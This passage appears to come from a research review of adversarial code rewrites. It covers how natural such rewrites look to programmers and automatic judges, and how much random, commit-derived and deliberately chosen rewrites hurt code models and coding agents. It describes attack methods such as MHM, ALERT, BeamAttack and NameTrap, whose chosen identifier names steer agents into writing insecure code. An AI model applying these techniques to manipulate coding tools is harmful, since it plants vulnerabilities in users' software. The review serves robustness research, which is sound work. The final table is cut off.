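Work on attacks is more urgent if adversarial rewrites look like code that people write. A model that fails on them may then also fail for ordinary users, and a reviewer may not notice anything odd. Several teams have asked programmers to rate rewrites, and others have tried to measure naturalness automatically. Their results differ widely, partly because the teams use "natural" to mean different things.

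### Three meanings of "natural"

A rewrite can be natural because programmers find it plausible, because they often write code like it, or because it comes from an edit someone made to a real project.

A rewrite can easily be natural in one of these senses but not in another. If it renames `count` to `tally`, most readers will find the new name plausible, but few programmers would choose it. Renaming `data` to `d` produces a very common kind of name but may make the code harder to follow. A developer in a hurry may commit a variable called `tmp2_final`, which is a real edit that is neither common nor pleasant to read. Reviewers often dislike what their colleagues write. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions.

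One rewrite from Le-Cong and colleagues is hard to classify as natural or unnatural. It changed the name `ctxt` to `context` in Jackson, a Java library, and a repair model called Incoder then fixed a bug it had previously failed to fix. They describe the new name as more meaningful, but the example's caption labels it "unnatural". Any Java programmer would find `context` plausible, but Jackson's developers had written `ctxt`, so they would be unlikely to make this edit.

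The two sides of the dispute need different meanings of "natural". Researchers who want to show that natural failures deserve attention first need to know how often programmers write the code that causes them. An attacker who wants to get past a reviewer only needs the code to be plausible, even if it is rare. Nearly all the human studies measure plausibility rather than frequency.

### How programmers rated ALERT, MHM and CODA

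Yang and colleagues asked four programmers, each with at least four years' experience, to rate rewrites of 100 short C functions. Each function appeared in three pairs, which showed the original beside a rewrite by ALERT, by MHM, and by a version of MHM that could use only ALERT's natural-looking names. The researchers highlighted the changed variables but didn't reveal which attack had produced each rewrite. The programmers scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

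ALERT averaged 3.95, and MHM with ALERT's names scored slightly lower. Ordinary MHM averaged 1.86 (Yang and colleagues give 2.18 in their introduction). ALERT's naturalness therefore came mostly from its list of permitted names, not from how it searches that list.

The statement combines two questions, which makes a middling score hard to interpret. For example, `queue` is a natural name, but it doesn't mean quite the same as `buffer`. The sample also leaned towards easy cases, because Yang and colleagues drew it from functions of at most 200 tokens on which all three attacks had succeeded. Longer functions may need more renaming before the model fails, and each new name might look wrong.

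Tian and colleagues copied this design to test CODA, which changes a program's structure as well as its names. For each of 15 trained models, they took ten programs and paired each program with three rewrites, one each by CODA, ALERT and CARROT. Four programmers rated the resulting 450 pairs. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, and CARROT, which also inserts dead code, averaged 2.94. ALERT scored higher than in the first study, but the two scores are hard to compare because the raters and programs were different.

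Tian and colleagues assume that structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, don't make code less natural. CODA's high score fits this assumption but doesn't test it, because the raters gave each pair one score that covered both structure and names.

### Do more effective attacks write stranger code?

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, ran five attacks on three models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. They used 4,000 test cases for each of three tasks: clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation. In total, they attacked more than 150,000 programs and queried the models over 100 million times.

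| Attack | What it changes | Average success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Names, chosen at random | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Names, chosen at random, most important variables first | 38.8% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names, similar in meaning to the original | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names, predicted from the surrounding code | 20.3% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Loops, branches, log statements and dead code | 12.1% | 446 |

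MHM succeeded almost three times as often as ALERT here, although ALERT had won in Yang and colleagues' comparison. This is probably mainly because Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's names, while Du and colleagues let it use any name. On vulnerability detection, ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT was 4.2%, compared with 53.6% in the earlier test. Du and colleagues used a set of artificial Java test programs on which CodeBERT was 98.7% accurate, while the earlier test used real C functions on which it was only 64% accurate.

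Du and colleagues conclude that more effective attacks produce less natural code. They measured naturalness automatically, without asking any programmers, using the share of names changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of characters edited, and the similarity between the original and the rewrite according to CodeBERT's internal vectors. MHM and WIR-Random, which had the highest success rates, made the largest changes and produced code least similar to the original. Du and colleagues suggest that strange names work well because they are unlike the code the model was trained on.

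The first two measures seem to make an attack look less natural simply because it succeeds more often. In a later test on another dataset, ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 0.14% of functions, and the reported share of names changed was 0.05%. An attack can't change that small a share of the names in one function, since changing one name out of ten is already 10%. The measure apparently counts every function on which the attack failed as unchanged.

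The trade-off isn't strict either. ACCENT succeeded nearly as often as WIR-Random while using names closer to the originals. Du and colleagues built BeamAttack, which improved on ALERT in both respects. They had noticed that a name's position affects how well an attack works. Even when MHM could change only one name in a function's header, it ruined 61% of CodeBERT's summaries. The best targets in clone detection were names in `for` loops, and in vulnerability detection they were names in `if` statements.

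A better search can make an attack more effective without making the code stranger. BeamAttack takes its candidate names from CodeBERT, as ALERT does. It starts with the names in the most promising positions and keeps several partial rewrites as it searches, so it is less likely than ALERT to get stuck. Across 18 comparisons, its average success rate was about a fifth higher than ALERT's, with 12% fewer queries, and it changed about 8% of names, compared with 11% for ALERT.

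### What ten developers thought of 1,178 rewrites

Before asking anyone to rate whether rewrites were natural, Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers and researchers to define the term. The interviewees had between 6 and 22 years' experience, and each interview lasted about 25 minutes. Three of the four were unsure what "natural" meant when applied to a code change. The team sorted the answers into 20 themes and then into four groups: coding conventions, readability, appropriateness and use of computing resources. All four interviewees had mentioned the first two, so the team counted a rewrite as unnatural if it made the original code less readable or broke its coding conventions.

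Ten other developers, with one to seven years' experience, then rated 1,178 rewrites of 225 real Java bugs from the Defects4J benchmark. Five of them judged each rewrite. They saw the change with the surrounding method, file and project, and answered one question about readability and one about conventions. If a developer agreed even weakly that the rewrite failed on readability or conventions, the researchers recorded a vote for "unnatural". A verdict required at least four matching votes.

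By this rule, 58.8% of the rewrites were natural and 19.3% were unnatural. The developers were split on the rest. The paper's detailed tables cover a slightly smaller set of 1,098 rewrites, with almost the same overall shares, and show large differences between kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Rewrites | Natural | Unnatural | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 854 | 61.0% | 15.9% | 23.1% |
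| Expressions, such as `i++` to `i = i + 1` | 140 | 67.1% | 7.1% | 25.7% |
| Whole statements, such as `for` to `while` | 104 | 25.0% | 65.4% | 9.6% |

The result for whole statements contradicts Tian and colleagues' assumption that structural changes are harmless to naturalness. One rule that the developers disliked swaps the two branches of an `if`. Here is a small example of what it does:

```java
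// Original
if (user == null) {
    return 0;
} else if (user.isGuest()) {
    return 1;
} else {
    return 2;
}

// Branches swapped
if (!(user == null)) {
    if (user.isGuest()) {
        return 1;
    } else {
        return 2;
    }
} else {
    return 0;
}
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the second has a negated condition and an extra level of nesting. When Le-Cong and colleagues showed the developers a similar rewrite of code from Mockito, a Java testing tool, four out of five said it was less readable. Developers may have responded better to Tian and colleagues' changes because CODA favours structures that are common in its reference programs, while Le-Cong and colleagues applied each rule wherever they could.

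Some of the renamings came from the same kind of name prediction that ALERT uses, and these could also be unnatural. In one function that finds the greatest common divisor of `u` and `v`, CodeBERT suggested renaming `v` to `V`, which breaks Java's naming convention. Nobody had selected these names for their effect on a model. An attack that picks from the same list might end up with stranger names on average if strange names fool the model better.

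The developers often disagreed. Two developers judging the same rewrite gave the same verdict about 69% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32. Requiring four matching votes removes the most doubtful cases. 78% of rewrites had four matching votes, but random voting at the same overall rate would have produced them for about 48%. The verdicts are therefore useful for comparing kinds of change but unreliable for any single rewrite.

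The criteria also compare each rewrite with the original, so a rewrite scores well if it leaves the code no worse. They can't measure how often programmers write either version. Most code people write is less readable than it could be, and a developer who maintains an untidy project sees plenty of code like that.

### How repair tools coped with natural rewrites

Le-Cong and colleagues next ran repair tools on the original and rewritten bugs. They graded each fix as wrong, as plausible if it passed the tests, or as correct if two of the researchers also approved it. They counted a rewrite as changing the outcome if the grade went up or down.

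Unnatural rewrites caused 25.2% of the changes in results across five tools, and 24.6% in a count covering seven. Le-Cong and colleagues call these cases false alarms. The name is harsh because the tool's result did change on a program that does the same thing. The alarm is false only if programmers never write such code, and the developers had judged how readable the code was rather than how often programmers write it.

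Unnatural rewrites were also only about 1.4 times as likely as natural ones to change the outcome. In the detailed tables, they made up 19.5% of the rewrites and 24.6% of the changed outcomes, while natural rewrites made up 58.4% and 52.4%. Discarding the unnatural rewrites would therefore leave about three quarters of the changed outcomes.

With natural rewrites alone, the outcome changed for between 8.8% and 29.4% of the 204 bugs that had any. These figures include improvements. Here are four of the seven tools:

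| Tool | Bugs with any change | Bugs with a worse fix | Originals fixed correctly | Natural rewrites fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SequenceR | 8.8% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Incoder | 21.1% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| RewardRepair | 23.0% | 15.7% | 19.6% | 15.2% |
| RepairLLaMA | 29.4% | 17.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% |

The first two columns of percentages are close to a worst-case measure, because each bug had about three natural rewrites and counted if the outcome changed for any of them. The last column is an average, so a bug with three rewrites counts as one third fixed if the tool fixes one of them. On this measure, the tools lost between 0.3 and 6.2 percentage points. A developer who reads only that natural rewrites affect up to 29.4% of bugs could easily overestimate how many fixes they would lose.

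SequenceR fixed fewer than one in ten of the original bugs, and a bug that it fails to fix both before and after a rewrite counts as unchanged, so its low figure doesn't make it the most robust tool. It lost 22% of the correct fixes it did produce, tied with RewardRepair for the largest share of any tool.

Because Defects4J is public, memorisation could explain part of these losses, as it could for Gemini-3's failures after renaming. Le-Cong and colleagues count losses from memorisation as a kind of fragility. They matter less to a developer working on private code, because the model has not memorised fixes for that code.

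### Measuring predictability

The developers' ratings took about 60 hours of work and cost about $800, so researchers would like a program to do the job. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model as it reads the code one token at a time. For a piece of code $c$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and a language model $M$, it is

$$H_M(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_M(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

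Here $p_M$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token given the preceding ones. Code that resembles the model's training data has low cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore reflects how common code is in practice more than how plausible it looks to a reader.

Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether cross-entropy could pick out the rewrites developers had called unnatural. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural rewrite has higher cross-entropy than a randomly chosen natural one. With four language models, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

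It failed because a small rewrite barely changes the predictability of a whole function. The scores before and after rewriting had a rank correlation of at least 0.96, so cross-entropy mostly measured how unusual the original code was. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore propose relative naturalness change, or RNC. For a transformation $T$ that turns a buggy program $b$ into $b'$, it is

$$\text{RNC}(T) = \frac{H_M(b') - H_M(b)}{H_M(b)}$$

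Suppose one rewrite raises a function's cross-entropy from 2.0 to 2.2, and another raises a different function's from 1.0 to 1.5. Cross-entropy alone makes the second rewrite look more natural, because 1.5 is lower than 2.2. RNC is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which correctly shows that the second is the bigger disturbance.

RNC's AUC was 0.70 with the language model CodeLlama and between 0.55 and 0.66 with the other three. Even at 0.70, it ranks a natural and an unnatural rewrite in the wrong order three times in ten. It also couldn't distinguish rewrites that developers narrowly called natural from those they narrowly called unnatural. It might help researchers remove the least natural rewrites from a large collection, but it can't replace developers' judgement.

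### GPT-4 as a judge

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, asked GPT-4 to score rewrites from 1 to 5. They told it to consider how well each new name matched its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. GPT-4 gave a 2 to one example in which an attack had changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and a method called `copy` to `create`. Attacks that build names from fragments of words can easily produce non-words like "Blace".

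Every attack had a low average score: 2.33 for BeamAttack, 1.94 for ALERT, 1.18 for WIR-Random and 1.16 for MHM. BeamAttack scored higher than ALERT, which is further evidence that a more effective attack can also be more natural. But ALERT's score is far below the 3.95 and 4.5 that programmers gave it in the earlier studies.

Six people with programming experience also scored the rewrites for Mu and colleagues. On ALERT's rewrites, their scores matched GPT-4's exactly 49% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. This agreement is unsurprising, because a judge who gave every rewrite a 2 would have done almost as well. Agreement on MHM's rewrites was 86%, which is also unsurprising because nearly all of them scored 1.

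Even so, the human scores must have been low too. If 90% of them were within a point of GPT-4's, their average for ALERT can't have been much above 2.7. Using GPT-4 instead of people therefore can't fully explain the gap between the studies. Yang and colleagues used only short C functions, while Mu and colleagues used longer Java code and a different scoring question. GPT-4's prompt also described the rewrites as adversarial, which may have biased it toward finding faults.

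Mu and colleagues also used the human scores to check other automatic measures. Du and colleagues' similarity and editing measures had an average correlation of about 0.44 in strength with the human scores, while their shares of changed names and tokens had only 0.21 to 0.30. This makes their evidence for a trade-off weaker than it looks. Perplexity, another way of expressing cross-entropy, had almost no correlation with the human scores. A smaller model that Mu and colleagues had trained to imitate GPT-4's scoring had the strongest correlation, at 0.68.

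That smaller model also scored 3,000 pieces of code that nobody had attacked. Between 4% and 9% of them scored 2 or less, depending on the dataset, and fewer than 40% got full marks. Such a model therefore rates some ordinary code as low for naturalness as it rates adversarial rewrites.

In all the human ratings of attacks, the raters could compare the rewrite with the original. A reviewer who receives new code from a stranger can't do this. The name `queue` may look like a poor substitute for `buffer`, but a reviewer who never saw `buffer` would have little reason to question it. The existing scores may therefore overstate how suspicious the rewrites would look in code review. Researchers could test this by mixing rewrites with untouched code and asking programmers to pick out the rewrites.

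## How much ordinary, random and deliberate rewrites hurt current coding agents

Researchers have measured how rewrites harm developer tools since at least 2023. According to Mahmud and colleagues, a study that year by Mastropaolo and colleagues found that minor changes to GitHub Copilot's input could significantly alter its suggestions, and the ReCode toolkit tested code generators on altered descriptions, function headers and syntax. Those tests gave a model one input and took one answer. A coding agent can read more files, run tests and try again, so it might recover from a change that would make a model with only one attempt fail.

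Between August and October 2026, three teams published tests of coding agents on random rewrites, on edits modelled on real commits, and on names chosen to cause harm. They used different tasks and measured failure differently, so their headline figures are hard to compare directly.

### Random rewrites of whole repositories

Mahmud and colleagues tested agents on 54 issue-resolution tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked subset of SWE-bench, and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. They ran four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) in each of two scaffolds. The simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, gives the model only a command line. OpenCode adds separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, and lets the model delegate work to sub-agents. The four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks make 16 configurations. Each agent ran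 20 times on the original version of each task and 20 times on rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

Each rewritten repository combined three of the 14 transformations, chosen at random. Nine change existing code, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` or splitting a string in two. The other five add code that has no effect, such as a method whose body never runs. One transformation renames local variables, but its safety rules leave it little to rename. It skips parameters, function names, loop variables and any variable that the code passes to a function, assigns more than once or sets to the result of a call.

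The agents' success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than one point in the other three. The average drop was small:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Success on original code | Average drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
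| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

Random rewriting lowered scores by about 2.2 points on average. The largest drop, 6.7 points, was for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in six of the 16 configurations, and chance alone would produce about one such result. Random rewriting therefore does seem to hurt these agents, but not by much.

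No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent but 0.5 in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus's drop was the largest in the experiment when it used mini-SWE agent, but the smallest of the four models when it used OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and task.

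Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. With 520 runs on each side, a drop on SWE-bench Pro has a standard error of up to about 2.6 points, and the difference between two models' drops is even less certain. Either way, a developer who picks a model for its robustness in one scaffold can't count on the same robustness in another.

### What one run per version can reveal

For a total of 20 runs, running an agent once on each of 20 versions gives the most precise average. Repeating runs on the same version averages out the agent's luck but not the differences in difficulty between versions.

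Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of runs on average. The variance of a single run on a random version is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Say that 0.04 of this comes from differences between versions and 0.12 from the agent's own randomness. Twenty runs on 20 versions then give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04+0.12}{20}} \approx 0.089$$

or about 9 points. Five runs on each of four versions give

$$\sqrt{\frac{5\times0.04+0.12}{20}} \approx 0.126$$

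or about 13 points, although they cost the same.

An error of 9 points is still too large to show much about any single task. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that only a change of roughly 25 points or more would be detectable. Of their 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, 14 had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Chance could produce up to about 22, so they are poor evidence that particular tasks are fragile. The totals are more convincing, since success fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79.

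The averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. Opus lost 50, 35 and 35 points on three tasks, which account for about two thirds of its 6.7-point drop. Some success rates rose sharply after rewriting, including MiniMax's, which gained 55 points on one task from the Seaborn plotting library.

### Paying more for the same fix

Random rewrites raised costs more consistently than they caused failures. Mahmud and colleagues compared only successful runs so that long, failing runs couldn't distort the result. On SWE-bench Verified, cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent.

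The rewrites mostly increased how much text the agents processed at each step, and changed the number of steps less. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. Agents often read more at each step, which longer files would cause. Opus in mini-SWE agent instead took about 20% fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified, but wrote more than twice as much at each one.

### Was the agent remembering the code?

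SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, so a model may have seen the code, and even the fix, during training. A rewrite could then hurt an agent's performance just by making this memory less useful. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by changing what agents saw of each project. (They are a different team from Chen, Sun and colleagues, who wrote the survey.) They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fix. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looked.

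They tested four models in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Original | Only names changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, new names lowered scores more than any other single change. Reordering lowered them by at most 3.4 points, and rewriting the code near the fix by at most 2.8. Mahmud and colleagues may therefore have found small drops partly because their rewrites leave most names unchanged.

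Chen and colleagues found good evidence that the models had memorized these tasks. They gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, but no code, and gradually revealed more of the issue. For more than 65% of tasks, each model produced specific details that were not in the prompt, such as which file needed fixing.

The evidence that memory explains the whole drop is weaker. On 110 tasks created after its release, GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 (17.27%) both before and after the changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that their changes don't make the tasks harder. But if the model had lost the same share of its successes as on the older tasks, it would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. To the extent that memory is the cause, the drop matters less for private software.

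A smaller experiment found no harm from extensive renaming. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) took 25 tasks from two Java projects and renamed about 900 identifiers in each. A language model suggested plausible names close in meaning to the old ones. Some versions also had restructured loops and branches or reordered methods. Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and Codex's changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points. None of these score changes was statistically significant in a paired comparison, and all were smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

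The result is reassuring about sensible renaming, but Drăgoi scored each fix by the share of tests it passed. An agent that fails to fix the bug can still pass most of a project's tests, so this score could stay high even if the agent fixed fewer bugs. The new names were also much closer to the originals than `LedgerSuite` is to `QuerySet`.

### Edits modelled on real commits

To find changes that developers make themselves, Zhu and colleagues started with 702,062 commits and kept 2,047 in C and C++ after removing duplicates and very small changes. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described up to three general kinds of edit in each commit. They grouped these descriptions into 48 kinds and tested the 21 most common, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, replacing nested branches with early exits, and moving a calculation out of a loop. They left out edits that only rename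 things.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then applied each kind of edit to codebases from CyberGym. The agent received no description of the security hole and had a budget of $2 or 100 steps.

Averaged over six combinations of model and scaffold, the success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% after one kind of edit. Newer models had the problem too. GPT-6 Sol in Codex fell from 53.3% to about 32%, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code from 26.7% to 17.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the best score both before and after, falling from 63.3% to 36.8%. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on six synthetic changes:

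| Change | Success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Reformat the code | 66.7% |
| Turn `if`–`else` into `switch` | 65.0% |
| Remove comments | 58.3% |
| Insert dead code | 53.3% |
| Turn loops into recursion | 31.6% |
| Rename identifiers | 23.3% |
| Average of the six synthetic changes | 49.7% |
| Average of the 21 mined edits | 36.8% |

The mined edits did more damage on average, but this depends on which synthetic changes the researchers included. Without reformatting and `switch`, which did no harm, the synthetic average would be 41.6%, close to the mined average. Renaming alone did more damage than any of the 21 mined edits, the worst of which left a success rate of about 25%. An attacker would use the most harmful change available, and the worst changes on the two lists did nearly equal damage.

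Combining three kinds of edits lowered the success rate to 20.0%. Separately, moving repeated code into shared functions left it at 33.3%, checking return values at 36.7%, and moving calculations out of loops at 33.3%. A real project accumulates many such edits over the years, so the combination may be closer to the difference between two distant versions of the same software.

### How natural the mined edits are

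These edits are natural in the sense that their patterns came from commits, but a language model made the actual changes and no developers rated the results. The edits were also often far bigger than the single-file commits behind the patterns. Moving repeated code into shared functions changed a median of 1,878 lines in six files. Giving things new names while keeping the old ones as aliases changed a median of 7,215 lines in more than 100 files. Developers do make sweeping changes like this, but not often all at once.

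The size of an edit doesn't explain the damage, though. The edit that did the most harm across the six combinations replaces raw pointers, whose memory programmers must release by hand, with objects that release it automatically. It changed a median of only 368 lines but lowered success by an average of 63% of its original level.

Some edits may also have made the task itself harder, because they add checks before memory operations or replace a fixed-size buffer with a container that can grow. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the known crashing input still caused a crash after each edit. But a new check could block other inputs that used to trigger the same vulnerability, leaving the agent with fewer ways to succeed.

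### Few tasks, all of them solved before

The number of tasks in the main results is unclear. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues describe selecting 186 tasks from 186 projects, but their measurements of edit size cover only 17 or 18 codebases per edit. Most of the success rates are also multiples of one thirtieth, which ten tasks with three runs each could produce. For example, 63.3% is 19 out of 30. The main results therefore probably come from 10 to 20 tasks. With ten tasks, a single run changes a success rate by 3.3 points, so the ranking of individual edits means little. Claude Sonnet 5's rise from 16.7% to 26.7% after an edit that locks shared data may reflect a difference of only three runs.

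The tasks were also ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, at a higher reasoning setting. In the main test, it succeeded on only 63.3% of runs on that same code. The different settings may explain part of the drop, but regression to the mean probably contributed, since an agent that solves a task by luck may fail it on a later run.

This makes the comparison of neighbouring commits hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues started with versions on which the agent had succeeded, then tested the commits before and after them. If the agent has a 63.3% chance of success on every run, two runs on identical code will have different outcomes about 46% of the time ($2 \times 0.633 \times 0.367$). So if the agent succeeds on one commit and fails on the next, that is weak evidence that the edit caused the failure.

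Rerunning the agent on the original code removes that kind of luck from the main experiment, but not luck in how somebody happened to write the code. Suppose each program has ten equivalent versions, and an agent always succeeds on five and always fails on the other five. If researchers choose only programs whose original version the agent can solve, the agent will score 100% on the originals and 44% on the rest, because it can solve only four of the other nine versions. Rewriting would seem to cause the drop, even though the originals are no easier in general.

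A test of reversed edits fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues took four kinds of edit and applied the opposite change to the original code, for example by copying shared functions back into the places that call them. They used four tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol's original success rate was 50.0%:

| Kind of edit | After the edit | After its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Move repeated code into shared functions | 41.7% | 8.3% |
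| Replace nested branches with early exits | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Add branches for platforms or versions | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Move calculations out of loops | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Every change lowered success, in either direction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage depends more on the edit than on its direction. The choice of tasks, or the agent's familiarity with the original code from training, could produce the same pattern. With three runs per task, each figure would come from only 12 runs, so the sizes of the drops are very uncertain. If extracting a function and copying it back both do harm, there's little reason to think that ordinary maintenance makes a project steadily harder for an agent to analyse. More likely, the agent's success varies widely between equivalent versions, and the benchmark began with versions the agent handled well.

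Mahmud and colleagues also chose tasks that Opus 4.5, one of the four models they tested, had solved on the original code. This may have inflated that model's drop of 6.7 points. The problem is less serious for the other three models, whose results the researchers didn't use to choose the tasks.

### More money and more thinking

The edits seem to do more than slow the agent down, because a larger budget did not eliminate the harm. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and six of the most harmful mined edits. Success stopped rising at $2 per task on the original code, and at $4 on the edited code, where it reached 41.7%. At $8, success was still about 20 points lower on the edited code.

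More reasoning didn't close the gap either. On the original code, success rose from 20.0% with no reasoning to 63.3% at the high setting, then fell to 58.3% at the maximum, where reasoning used up too much of the fixed budget. On the edited code, success peaked at 33.2%, at the maximum setting.

A closer look at six tasks suggests why. The agent ran out of budget in only 20% of its failures. In the other 80%, it submitted an input that didn't trigger the hole and stopped. Failed runs also produced less text than successful ones, averaging 7,091 output tokens against 8,685. For most failures, then, a larger budget could help only if the scaffold made the agent keep looking.

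### When agents try to undo a rewrite

An agent that recognises a rewrite can try to reverse it. Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs, most of them chosen because something unusual seemed to have happened, and found that reactions varied widely. On one task, MiniMax checked the commit history, saw that the strange code had arrived in the latest commit, and restored the earlier version. On another, Qwen reported several times that it had reset the repository before it did so. Opus simplified some always-true conditions and kept those changes in its final fix, which added chances to break something. On a different task, Opus read rewritten code repeatedly and never mentioned anything odd.

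Noticing a rewrite didn't always help the agent. After Kimi changed a testing library, a test failed near a string that the generator had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string rather than its own change, and submitted an incorrect fix. Mahmud and colleagues had limited the most conspicuous insertions to prevent resets, so the small average drop they reported applies to rewrites that agents usually left in place.

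To test whether the damage could be undone, Zhu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol spend up to $8 rewriting a codebase to make the hole easier to find, before the usual $2 analysis. When they also told it which kind of change they had made, it recovered 25.9 points on synthetic changes but only 3.5 on mined edits.

On the mined edits, this means success rose from roughly 30% to 33%, still 30.1 points below the 63.3% on the original code. The synthetic figure can't be an average over all six changes, because adding 25.9 points to 49.7% would give 75.6%, more than on the original code. It probably covers only the two harmful changes, renaming and recursion. In that case, success rose from about 27% to 53%, which recovers most of the loss.

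An agent that knows to look for misleading names can spot them easily and choose better ones after reading what the code does. Recognising a shared function as a recent edit is much harder, since every project has plenty of shared functions. Undoing that edit might not help anyway, because the reversed edits also lowered success. Renaming may therefore be the most damaging single change when an agent works on the code as given, but one of the least damaging if the agent cleans up the code first.

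### Chosen names against random names

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for rewrites that would hurt a particular model, which neither Mahmud and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues did, and also measured the effect of random names. In the experiment, an agent completes an unfinished Python file from a public project after an attacker has changed names in the file to suggest an insecure way of writing the missing part. The file contains no hidden instructions or insecure code. The attack succeeds if either of two automatic scanners finds the intended weakness, such as outdated encryption, in the completed file.

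The researchers compared these names with random ones and with neutral ones. Six agents used the same model, a compressed version of Qwen-3.5-27B:

| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | Chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| mini-SWE agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
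| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |
| Average | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

Deliberately chosen names produced the weakness 2.6 times as often as random names, and they produced it more often with every agent. This is the clearest measurement here of the difference between choosing names deliberately and choosing them at random.

Chang and colleagues report a rate of zero for the original files because they kept a file only if the agent had avoided the weakness in all ten attempts. An agent that writes the weakness 10% of the time would still pass this screen about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so some of the failures under neutral names might also have appeared in the original files if the agent had made more attempts. The comparison with random names avoids most of this problem, because all the names were tested on files screened in the same way.

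But the attacker also tested the chosen names, trying up to ten rounds of renaming on each file and keeping a version only after a test completion had shown the weakness. Chang and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for random names. With one, random names would probably have scored higher, since the filter favours versions that often produce the weakness. The 19-point gap is a fair estimate of what an attacker gains by choosing and testing names, but it overstates how much of that gain comes from the names' meaning.

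The averages also leave out files for which the attacker's search failed. In a larger test with ten models, the researchers started with 200 files for each model, and the search produced 67 usable files with OpenCode, 108 with Claude Code and 121 with Codex. The initial screen removed some files before the search, so the search's own failure rate isn't clear. An attacker who needs to succeed with one particular file should expect worse odds than 31.1%.

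The attack's success rate again depended on the scaffold. Against Gemma-4-31B, it was 75.0% in OpenCode, 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. Against GPT-5.4-mini, it ranged from 5.0% to 12.0%. All ten models are fairly small or inexpensive, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed against the strongest models.

A deliberate attack can also do worse than random rewrites. *XOXO* (2025), by Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, describes how an attacker could influence coding assistants by changing project code that the assistants collect automatically. When Chang and colleagues ran this earlier attack on their own targets, it succeeded only 2.1% of the time, less often than random renaming. The comparison is rough because they limited the attack to 200 queries and did not give separate results for each agent.

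### What the three experiments support together

The table below restates the results as the share of successful runs. In the naming experiment, a run was successful if the agent avoided the intended weakness.

| Experiment | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
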